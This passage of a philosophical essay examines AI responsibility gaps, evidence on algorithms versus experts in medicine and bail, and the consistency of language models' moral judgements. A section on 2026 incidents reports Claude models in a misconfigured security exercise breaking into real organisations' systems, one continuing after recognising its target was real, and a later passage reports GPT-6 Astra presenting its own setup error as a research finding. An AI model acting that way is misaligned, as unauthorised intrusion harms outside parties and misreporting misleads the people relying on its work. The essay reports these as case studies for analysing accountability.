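Other philosophers accept that nobody is responsible when the harm occurs, but think somebody can become responsible. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior officer sign a "blank check", accepting in advance the blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons do. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, objects that blame requires fault. We can blame an officer who was at fault without any declaration, and an officer who was not at fault does not become blameworthy by declaring herself so, just as nobody comes to deserve hatred by announcing that they deserve it.

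Kiener thinks that people can take on answerability instead, even after the harm has happened. By saying that she takes responsibility, a person obliges herself to explain what happened, and perhaps also to apologise, ask after the victims and prevent a repetition. He compares this to promising, which gives the other person a new claim and the power to waive it. People who have been harmed have an interest in being owed an explanation, not just in being offered one. Kiener limits the power to take on answerability to people who were involved in developing or using the system, because a stranger who claimed responsibility for the man's death would probably only insult his family.

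A weakness of relying on people to take responsibility voluntarily is that nobody may come forward. Trystan Goetze argues in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that computing professionals should take responsibility for harms that are not their fault, because their role leaves them "morally entangled" with the systems they build. Nyholm and Lang make a similar proposal for healthcare. They hold that opaque medical AI creates responsibility gaps, but that using it is permissible if the people involved voluntarily take on some responsibility for things they are not strictly to blame for. Before it switches a system on, a hospital could make this more dependable by naming the person who will answer for it.

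A person who takes responsibility in this way must answer to the family, and she may also promise compensation. But she does not become blameworthy, so the culpability gap remains.

### Too many responsible people

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argued that the responsibility gap was never there. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be appalling if the driver told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. They are entitled to hear from him what happened and that he took care, even if they already know it. Kiener concludes that people are morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this *strict* moral answerability because it does not require fault.

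When an AI system causes harm, many people meet this condition. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software speeds up when it mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. The owner has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. On Kiener's view, the engineer and the owner are each answerable for the whole crash, because sharing responsibility does not reduce each person's part. The same goes for testers, interface designers and regulators who contributed, though those who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to answer for it.

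Kiener admits that this creates a new problem, because we cannot in practice demand answers from everyone, and picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. His earlier proposal helps here, since if one of the answerable people volunteers to answer, the others have not singled her out unfairly. His new account also removes a common objection to that proposal, that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing, because on that account she was already answerable.

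Many philosophers would reject strict answerability. David Shoemaker, for example, denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgement about anything. I find it hard to explain otherwise why the driver must not walk away, but even if Kiener is right about him, the AI case differs in one respect. "I did my best, and it was beyond my control" may be all that the child's parents can ask of the driver. If forty engineers each said the same to the family of the man on the ventilator, the family would still not know why the system ordered his death. Kiener replies that being answerable does not require a detailed explanation. That is a fair point about what the engineers owe, but it means his account can leave the moral accountability gap partly open.

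He treats blame as an open question. Blame can be appropriate if an inquiry uncovers fault, but he asks why we should still want someone to blame if it does not.

### Gaps we could live with

The last reply is that not every such harm needs someone to answer for it. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges pessimists to say more clearly when gaps arise and why they would be bad. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that we already tolerate some gaps, since bridges occasionally collapse although nobody was culpable. We accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions, and Simpson and Müller would accept the same of machines if the risk to each person is as low as feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they object that engineers know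 what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas for AI this is still disputed.

John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that some gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs or fails somebody. If two patients need the last ventilator, whoever chooses between them may feel the burden of that decision for life. Leaving the choice to another person only moves the burden, but a machine would not feel it. Danaher thinks this is an advantage, which we can have only if we do not insist on holding someone responsible afterwards.

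This is a good reason to spare a doctor from guilt. It is less clearly a reason to deny an explanation to the family of the patient who lost out. Even if nobody is to blame, the hospital could tell them why it uses a machine for such choices and what rule the machine follows. So I think this reply is a good reason to reject the demand for blame in some cases, but mostly not the demand for answers. Rejecting both would leave the family with compensation at most.

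### A wrongful withdrawal

Suppose the ward system, running autonomously, orders the withdrawal and the man dies. A review then finds that sedatives had partly caused his coma. His kidneys were failing, so the drugs stayed in his blood unusually long, and the system treated their effects as signs of brain damage. Nobody can be certain he would have woken up, but his chances were far better than 5%. Suppose also that the people involved were in the following positions.

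| | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests had shown more errors in patients with kidney failure, and the documentation mentioned this | The training data, the tests, the warnings and any built-in limits |
| Hospital | The managers had the documentation but had not read that part | Whether the system could act alone, at what threshold and for which patients |
| Doctor on duty | Nothing about the weakness, and nothing about the order until afterwards | Nothing at the time of the withdrawal |
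| Regulator | The average error rate, but not the rate for patients with kidney failure | Whether to permit autonomous use and what evidence to demand |

None of them foresaw this man's death, but that does not excuse the hospital. Its managers are in much the same position as the gym employee who threw away the instruction booklet. The managers could easily have learned of the weakness and excluded patients with kidney failure, so they are to blame, and there is no culpability gap.

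Sparrow's remark that a warning passes responsibility to the buyer seems too generous to the developer here. The developer knew about the problem and could have prevented the system from acting alone on such patients, and a sentence deep in the documentation is a weak substitute for doing so. Whether the regulator was at fault depends on whether a competent regulator would have asked for separate figures for different patient groups. Even if the regulator was not at fault, it contributed to the death and had a duty to guard against such deaths, so on Kiener's account it is answerable.

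The doctor on duty did not contribute to the death, so she does not satisfy Kiener's condition. But she is the person the family is most likely to meet. If the hospital leaves her to face them alone, it asks her to answer for a decision its managers made. If she had approved the withdrawal, her position would be more complicated, as a later section discusses.

In a different version of the case, the developer tested the system thoroughly on patients with kidney failure, the regulator checked the results, and the managers read everything. The error arose from a rare combination of drugs that no reasonable test would have included. If it was reasonable to let the system act alone, nobody is at fault, and the culpability gap is real. The hospital can still pay compensation, and it still owes the family an explanation of why it trusted the system, how it checked it and what it will change.

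Patients also die of unforeseeable reactions under careful surgeons, but relying on a machine can change what reasons are available for treating a particular patient. A surgeon can usually say why she thought it right to operate on him. A hospital that relied on a machine can explain why it used the system for patients in general, but may have no further reason to give about him.

### The incidents of 2026

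Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. The models were doing security exercises that a partner company had built. According to their instructions, they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's earlier report on three of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), states that neither company knew about the misconfiguration.

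Neither company intended or foresaw the break-ins, and nobody was directing the models at the time. This resembles the gap that Matthias described, except that the ignorance was avoidable. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the exercises as they ran would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had been relying largely on a single layer of protection and that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic had also deliberately switched off the models' usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, which gave it more reason than usual to make sure that the exercises were sealed off.

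The kind of harm was also foreseeable, even if the victims were not. The exercises asked the models to break into computers, so an open connection was an obvious risk. Both companies seem to have been careless, though their shares of the blame depend on which of them was supposed to check the connection. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two.

The models' conduct complicates the question of who is responsible. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. A person misled in this way would have a good excuse, and we would hold whoever misled him responsible. By September, the company instead thought that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their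 task. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but another recognised this and carried on, assuming that the target was part of the exercise.

A person who behaved like that would lose much of the excuse. If the models are not moral agents, however, the blame does not pass to them. The revised account instead focuses on how Anthropic trained them, which the company controlled in a way that it did not control the partner's setup. Matthias's argument is stronger here. Anthropic had reported milder forms of this behaviour before, but its tests before release did not show that the problem was so severe, and it could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in training. It is hard to judge from outside whether more testing would have been reasonable.

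Strict answerability is easier to establish than blame. Both companies contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against it, so both owe the affected organisations an explanation, even if Anthropic cannot fully explain why its models behaved as they did. Kiener's problem of abundance hardly arises with two companies, but it would arise if someone asked which of their employees should answer.

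In July Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This resembles what Kiener means by taking responsibility, because it gives the affected organisations one company to turn to. But the statement is about fixing the problem, and in it Anthropic appeals to "blameless" reviews, in which people investigate a failure without looking for culprits. It does not make Anthropic solely to blame or excuse the partner from answering for its own part.

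The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July had not noticed the break-ins. They could not have demanded an explanation if the company had not searched its own records and told them. The company has since signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, which will investigate with access to records and employees. This is a form of accountability, but it depends on the company's consent, as a hospital inquiry would if the hospital could decide whether to hold one.

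## Whether machines with more data decide more reliably

Professionals often say that their work takes judgement, which no machine can exercise. Susskind and Susskind think that asking how a machine could exercise judgement is the wrong question. They ask instead what problem judgement solves, and answer that it is uncertainty. People go to a doctor or a lawyer because they do not understand their situation well enough to know what to do. The question is then whether a machine can handle uncertainty better than a person, and the Susskinds think that in many cases it clearly can, because it can use far more data.

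One example is a system from Stanford University that judges from a photograph whether a skin lesion is cancerous, about as accurately as leading dermatologists. It looks for similarities between the photograph and 129,450 past cases rather than reasoning as a dermatologist would. That is more cases than any doctor could expect to see in a lifetime.

### The AI fallacy

The Susskinds use the term "AI fallacy" for the belief that a machine can match experts only by copying how they think. They once made this mistake themselves. In the 1980s Richard Susskind helped build a program that told people whether they had run out of time to sue under a British law on latent damage. It worked because the leading expert on that law could explain his reasoning, which the developers turned into rules. Chess champions cannot explain their play this way and talk instead about intuition and experience, so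 the Susskinds assumed no machine would beat one. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. It could consider up to 330 million moves a second, while a great player explores perhaps a hundred in a turn.

A doctor's inability to put her judgement into words doesn't show whether a machine can match it. Chess has fixed rules and a definite result, and the skin-cancer system learned from photographs that came with a diagnosis. Many professional decisions have neither advantage, so someone has to test the machine on the decision in question.

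The Susskinds' argument also covers only uncertainty about facts. More patient records could change the ward system's 5% estimate, but they could not settle whether a 5% chance of waking is worth several more weeks on a ventilator.

### What a track record can prove

The form of such a test depends on whether the decision has what Moor called clear standards, where a record of successes is enough, or fuzzy ones, where the justifications count too. A biopsy can usually settle whether a lesion was cancerous, so the skin-cancer system can be judged by its record. Moor's example of fuzzy standards is a professor's grading. Nobody can count her mistakes, so the best check is to ask why she gave particular students the grades she did.

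His medical example was MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on antibiotics. It applied more than 200 rules and could show a doctor how it had reached its advice. Experts disagreed about the right treatment in some cases, so the program could not have a complete record of right and wrong answers. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable 75% of the time. This result was encouraging, but it measured agreement with experts, so a program would have scored lower for being right where the experts were wrong.

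MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules that produced its advice, whereas a modern language model can write a persuasive justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Reading the model's justification is still a good way to find out whether that answer is defensible, but it is weaker evidence than MYCIN's explanations were that the next answer will be defensible too.

Moor adds that justifications matter even under clear standards if the record is missing or untrustworthy. He also warns against accepting "the computer says so" from anyone who has not tested the computer on the decision at issue. For example, a company might announce that a computer has decided to lay off a fifth of the staff, when the computer only worked out which fifth had the least seniority.

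### Formulas against experts

Psychologists were comparing experts with statistical methods long before modern AI. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's, and concluded that the evidence strongly favoured the formula. In one early comparison, a formula predicted which psychiatric patients would benefit from shock therapy much better than the hospital's psychiatric staff did. The formula used the kind of impressionistic ratings the staff usually made, so the staff had apparently noticed the right things but combined them badly.

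According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, this early conclusion has stood up well. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Formulas and other mechanical methods were on average about 10% more accurate than experts, but they did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that clinicians were more accurate in no more than 5% of studies.

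The philosophers Bishop and Trout think that experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence, and sometimes to replace their own judgement with a formula that a smart eight-year-old could work out.

This research favours machines, but it offers little support for the idea that their advantage comes from having more data. Many of the formulas were simple and used less information than the experts had. Their main advantage seems to be consistency. A formula gives the same fact the same weight every time, while a tired or distracted clinician may not.

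Adding information does not always make predictions more accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables. *Psychological AI* reports that its predictions are no more accurate than those of poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. A system with many variables can pick up accidental patterns in old cases that do not recur in new ones. The article recommends selecting a few variables and even rounding off their weights, giving up some precision on past cases to predict future ones better.

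### Judges deciding on bail

The best-known comparison in law concerns bail. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, the judge must consider only what the defendant would do if released, and in New York only whether he would return to court. The decision therefore looks like a pure prediction with a clear standard.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on some of the cases and tested it on others. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court.

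It is harder to show that the algorithm would have done better overall, because nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. A judge might jail a man with a mild record because he threatened a witness in the courtroom. If his file does not mention the threat, he looks the same to the algorithm as men who were released and came back to court, so it rates him as safe. Researchers who assume he would have behaved as those men did will credit the algorithm with a good decision, even though the judge was right.

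Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour after release was on record, and asked which of them a stricter judge should have jailed. If judges were good at ranking defendants by risk, the additional people jailed by stricter judges would be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges would release.

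Stricter judges did not consistently jail the riskiest defendants first. Judges in the second most lenient fifth could have made all their additional jailings from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only 33.2% came from that group. Compared with the most lenient fifth, stricter judges jailed an extra 13.0% of all defendants and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction by jailing only an extra 6.3%.

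The main results require more guesswork because they depend on how people whom judges had jailed would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated this from the behavior of similar defendants who went free. In this simulation, the algorithm could either reduce failures to appear by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail 41.8% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. The researchers found broadly similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges could see and the algorithm could not. They also found that the gains were possible while reducing the proportion of Black and Hispanic people in jail. They suggest using such algorithms to help judges instead of replacing them.

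The researchers then trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions. Releasing defendants in order of their predicted likelihood of release produced better results than the judges achieved. This is surprising, since the judges had the whole file and could also see the defendant. The algorithm did better by following the judges' usual pattern more consistently than they did. When they departed from it, they seem to have been responding mostly to things that did not matter, perhaps their own mood or the defendant's appearance.

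The missing outcomes are a more serious problem for the ward system. Suppose doctors have long believed that a certain brainwave pattern means a patient will not recover, and so withdraw treatment when they see it. Nearly all these patients then die. A system trained on the hospital's records would learn that the pattern predicts death, even if many of the patients would have woken if treatment had continued. Adding records from other hospitals wouldn't correct this if doctors there shared the belief.

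### When to overrule the machine

Meehl himself described a case in which the expert should ignore the formula. The formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but the expert knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data.

Thompson (1985), in *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, argued that this difficulty affects every special-purpose system with a complicated task. The designers decide in advance which features of a situation matter. Testing the system in simulation will not reveal what they left out, because the simulated cases use the same list of features. This is harmless for a thermostat, since temperature is almost always the only thing that matters. But in 1960 an American missile-warning system, working exactly as specified, raised an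 alert when its radar picked up echoes from the rising moon.

Thompson concluded that only something with general intelligence, able to notice a fact that is normally irrelevant, should take such decisions unsupervised. Today's language models are much less like the special-purpose systems he described. A model that reads the nurses' notes could take account of the broken leg, or of a threat in the courtroom, but only if someone had written it down. Thompson also doubted that any test could reliably show that a system will cope with the unexpected, and this concern applies to general systems too.

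Unusual facts are a good reason to let professionals overrule a system, but only if they can tell which of those facts matter to the decision. Suppose a system decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 900 right. A professional reviews them and reverses 100 decisions, of which 30 were wrong and 70 were right. The number of correct decisions falls from 900 to 860.

More generally, if she reverses *R* decisions and *E* of them were errors, she gains *E* correct decisions and loses *R* − *E*. The total changes by

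*E* − (*R* − *E*) = 2*E* − *R*,

which is positive only if *E* is more than half of *R*. Her reversals help only if more than half of them fall on errors. In the example she needed more than 50 and found 30.

The professional in this example is better than chance at spotting the system's errors. The system was wrong in 10% of cases, so reversing 100 decisions at random would have caught about 10 errors, and she caught three times as many. She would have done better to act only on her strongest doubts. If she had reversed 20 decisions and been right about 15 of them, the number of correct decisions would have risen to 910. As the system improves, she has to be more selective. If it gets 990 cases right, there are only 10 errors left to find, and reversing 20 decisions cannot raise the total even if she finds them all.

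The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but often they are not. Suppose all 100 reversals cancelled a proposal to withdraw a ventilator, and that withdrawing it from someone who would have recovered is nine times as bad as continuing treatment in vain. The 30 patients she saved then count for 270, against 70 for the patients whose treatment she prolonged, so her reversals were worthwhile even though they lowered the number of correct decisions. With that weighting, she should cancel any withdrawal that has more than a 10% chance of being a mistake. The weighting cannot be derived from a record of accuracy, so someone has to choose it.

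Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who can override an algorithm's recommendations. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so that leniency alone did not make a judge look worse. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate at which defendants missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

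However, 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges, and the defendants in those cases looked similar on paper. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail.

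Some bail cases do involve "broken legs", facts that the algorithm lacks and that justify overriding it, and a minority of judges can spot them. If a court knew who these judges were, it could let them override the algorithm more freely than the rest. It could not identify them by experience, because they had served for about as long as the other judges.

### Predicting the wrong thing

A system that predicts very accurately can still be a poor guide to a decision if it predicts something other than what the decision is about. What people care about is often hard to measure, so developers use a proxy target, a measurable quantity that stands in for it.

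In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs who should get extra help. Algorithms of this type affected millions of patients. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that, among patients the algorithm classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients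 among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

More data of the same kind would not have solved this problem. With millions more bills to learn from, the algorithm would have predicted spending more accurately and reproduced the unequal access just as closely. Checking its predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the problem. To find it, someone had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict, and then compare the scores with a separate measure of illness.

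A similar problem arises in law. The Susskinds mention a system that predicts US Supreme Court decisions as accurately as leading legal scholars, using 200 years of cases with up to 240 variables for each. Such a system would be very useful to a client considering an appeal, but it would be a bad way to decide the appeal itself. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* points out that judges' decisions reflect bias and irrelevant circumstances such as the time of day. A system has to take these factors into account to predict the decisions well, so improving its accuracy can make it less just.

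Even the bail study has this weakness, since people also fear that released defendants will commit crimes. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm, trained to predict failure to appear in court, also reduced other crimes, including violent ones. Training it to predict violent crimes instead could have worked better still, reducing murder, rape and robbery by 57.3% without jailing more people.

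A developer might train a medical system to predict whether patients leave hospital alive, because every hospital records that. A man on a ventilator may care much more about whether he would recognise his children. The system could predict survival very accurately and still mislead anyone who uses its output to answer that question.

### Recent comparisons with doctors and lawyers

Most of the research above concerns systems that predict one outcome from a fixed list of facts. Language models can do much more of a professional's job, and they have done very well at diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, compared an AI system with experienced general physicians on 304 difficult cases from a medical journal. Each started with a short description of the patient and had to ask questions and order tests before naming the disease.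 The AI system was right in 80% of cases, and the physicians averaged 20%. The comparison exaggerates the difference on an ordinary ward, because the physicians could not look anything up or consult a colleague, as they would in practice, and few of their real patients have such unusual diseases. But these limitations are unlikely to account for all of such a large gap, and newer models are considerably more capable.

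Deciding what to do for a patient, which doctors call management, is a different task from diagnosis. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), by Anil Palepu and colleagues at Google, compared an AI system with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios in which actors played patients over several visits. Specialists who did not know which plans came from the AI judged its management at least as good as the physicians' and its treatments more precise. These results are also impressive, but they rest on specialists comparing plans with each other and with clinical guidelines, whereas each diagnosis in the Microsoft study was either right or wrong. Because the patients were actors, the study could not show which plans would have led to better recoveries.

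The evidence from law is more mixed. In a 2025 study by the testing company Vals AI, at least one AI tool scored above a group of lawyers on four of seven tasks, including answering questions about documents. The lawyers did better at marking up changes to contracts. On *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a very hard set of tests covering law and ten other fields, the best model scored 12%. AI systems still have plenty to learn, but showing that lawyers are ahead would require lawyers' scores on the same legal tasks.

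Tests with clear answers may also overstate how well models do everyday professional work. The research organisation Epoch AI examined this by giving models its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, which had six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria that the organisation applies to its employees. They did better at well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that involve judgement.

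OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made an error that looks rather like missing a broken leg. In an experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would have suspected the setup. However, Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate their chart-making.

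The organisation repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the employee standard. A hospital or law firm cannot assume that a model with top benchmark scores will do acceptable work. Epoch's tasks are not medical or legal, and one organisation's standards may be unusually strict, so these results don't contradict the ones on diagnosis. They suggest a system can far outperform doctors at identifying a rare disease and still produce work an employer would send back.

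## Whether machines are reliable on moral questions

Moral questions have what Moor called fuzzy standards, and no later outcome shows that a moral verdict was right. If a doctor keeps a patient on a ventilator and the patient wakes up three weeks later, this shows that recovery was possible, but not whether the treatment was right. It may have been wrong if the patient had refused it in advance, and it may have been right even if the patient had died.

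Researchers use substitutes for a track record to assess whether a machine is reliable on moral questions. They check whether it agrees with ethics experts or the public, gives the same verdict on equivalent cases, or gives good reasons. A machine could do well on any of these measures and still judge badly. Experts and majorities can be wrong, a doctor who always favours the richer patient is consistent, and a good advocate can find respectable reasons for a verdict chosen in advance. The measures are still useful because failing one can be strong evidence that a machine is unreliable. For example, a system whose verdict depends on which option is listed first is unreliable, whatever the right verdict is.

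### Agreement with experts and with the public

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early program called MedEthEx, which learned from one medical ethicist. The ethicist worked through scenarios such as a patient refusing treatment. She scored how strongly each response bore on four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and said which response was right. The program then searched for a rule that fitted all her verdicts. It needed one definite answer to each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and at best it could predict what its trainer would say. No test comparable to a biopsy can settle a dispute between ethicists, and some choices may have no best answer, as the next section discusses.

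Most tests instead use the public as the standard. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why some act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, was or was not wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best answers from 68 students on an introductory philosophy course. The participants did not know that a machine was involved, and only seven guessed it.

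Participants rated the writer of GPT-4's passages as more virtuous, trustworthy, fair and intelligent than the human writer, though not more compassionate. The preference was widespread but modest. On a scale where 10 would mean preferring the machine on every passage, the median score for overall quality was 1.4. After learning that a machine had written half of the passages, 80% of participants correctly identified its passages more than half the time, often citing word choice and length. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that style also explains the ratings.

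*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a more demanding standard than undergraduates, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 of the column's dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with some skepticism, given how difficult the column's questions are.

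Another comparison with Appiah handled style and expertise better. Knowledge at Wharton reports that researchers took 20 of his published answers and gave GPT-4 an example of his writing to imitate. The judges were 69 business students, 100 members of the public, and 18 experts, including academics, pastors and a rabbi. All three groups rated the advice highly, and those who saw both versions could not tell which was which.

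Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so people probably like their advice at least as much now. These experiments are good evidence that people find a machine's moral advice at least as convincing as a thoughtful person's. But each reader saw one answer to one wording of the question, so they could not have known whether different wording would have produced the opposite advice.

### Consistency across equivalent questions

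Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 the same problems as 285 Americans. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group. The researchers varied whether an option required acting or doing nothing.

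In the group problems, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. The models were also biased towards answering "no". Using everyday conflicts adapted from an internet forum, the researchers asked about a behaviour and then about its opposite. The switch moved people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

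The likely source of these biases is the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes a final experiment in which the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, while the version without this training did not. Developers train assistants partly by asking people which answers they prefer. That would explain how people can favor a model's answers in the comparisons above even though the model contradicts itself.

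A bias towards inaction matters a lot when a patient is already on a ventilator. A system with this bias might advise a doctor against withdrawing it, but also against stopping a withdrawal that a colleague has already arranged. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built 218 pairs of cases with this structure in *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend will kill it humanely only if the driver gives permission. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. If a model refuses both to give permission and to object, its answers don't reflect a consistent judgement about whether the deer should be killed.

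Eight models gave this contradictory pair of answers in 6% to 55% of cases, averaging 30%. In three families of models, the larger model did so less often than the smaller one. The cases were chosen to be divisive, and on a random sample the average was about 17%. Five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, ranged from 6% to 25%.

Telling the models to reason step by step before answering cut the average from 30% to 14%, but some of this improvement was illusory because the models more often made the opposite mistake of recommending action in both versions. Telling them to answer, argue against their answer and then answer again raised the average to 40%, perhaps because they had already committed to doing nothing.

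Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked whether such contradictions show that models lack moral judgements or only that yes-or-no questions measure those judgements badly. Huang put 20 dilemmas to ten frontier models in 1.35 million trials, varying whether the question asked about approving or opposing, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91, mostly from a pull towards the word "no" and otherwise from a pull towards whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the ordinary test, but with neutral labels it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer.

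The results were much better when the models could state a decision in their own words. Two other models read these statements and almost always agreed about which option the first model had chosen. The choices also fitted well with the models' separate ratings on numerical scales. So the models seem to have fairly stable views on these dilemmas, which a forced "yes" or "no" can hide. However, the dilemmas were familiar and their text never changed, so the results only show stability when the models are asked different questions about the same story.

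*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a more pessimistic result. If someone thinks that harming a civilian is worse than betraying an ally, that betraying an ally is worse than destroying a shrine, and that destroying the shrine is worse than harming the civilian, her choices are inconsistent because no ranking of wrongs can fit them. The researchers asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, in 12 sets of comparisons for each model. The model's choices fitted a single ranking at least loosely in 36 of the 60 sets, and firmly in only eight. Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases.

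When averaged across all their answers, four of the five models appeared to share a sensible set of priorities, with physical harm as the worst wrong. For most of them, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. A developer who reports only averages could therefore credit a model with values it does not apply in any particular case.

These results are less at odds with Huang's than they seem. Wasson and colleagues ran the models without reasoning and read off the probability of the first word of the answer, the kind of measurement Huang found to be distorted. People also change their moral choices when the order of the options changes, though usually less than models do. A hospital could reduce the problem by letting the system reason, having it state its recommendation in full, and asking the question both ways. If the recommendations conflict, the doctor knows not to rely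 on either.

### Good reasons and moral competence

A system should at least be consistent, but it should also identify what matters in a case and give it appropriate weight. Some researchers therefore grade a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. For *MoReBench* (2025), philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis of each dilemma should contain. The models' analyses covered roughly 60% to 75% of the points.

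Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think it was unfair to compare the models' essays with the philosophers' checklists, because essays rarely mention everything. When they asked models to write checklists too, those from three frontier models captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points and added many relevant ones the philosophers had left out.

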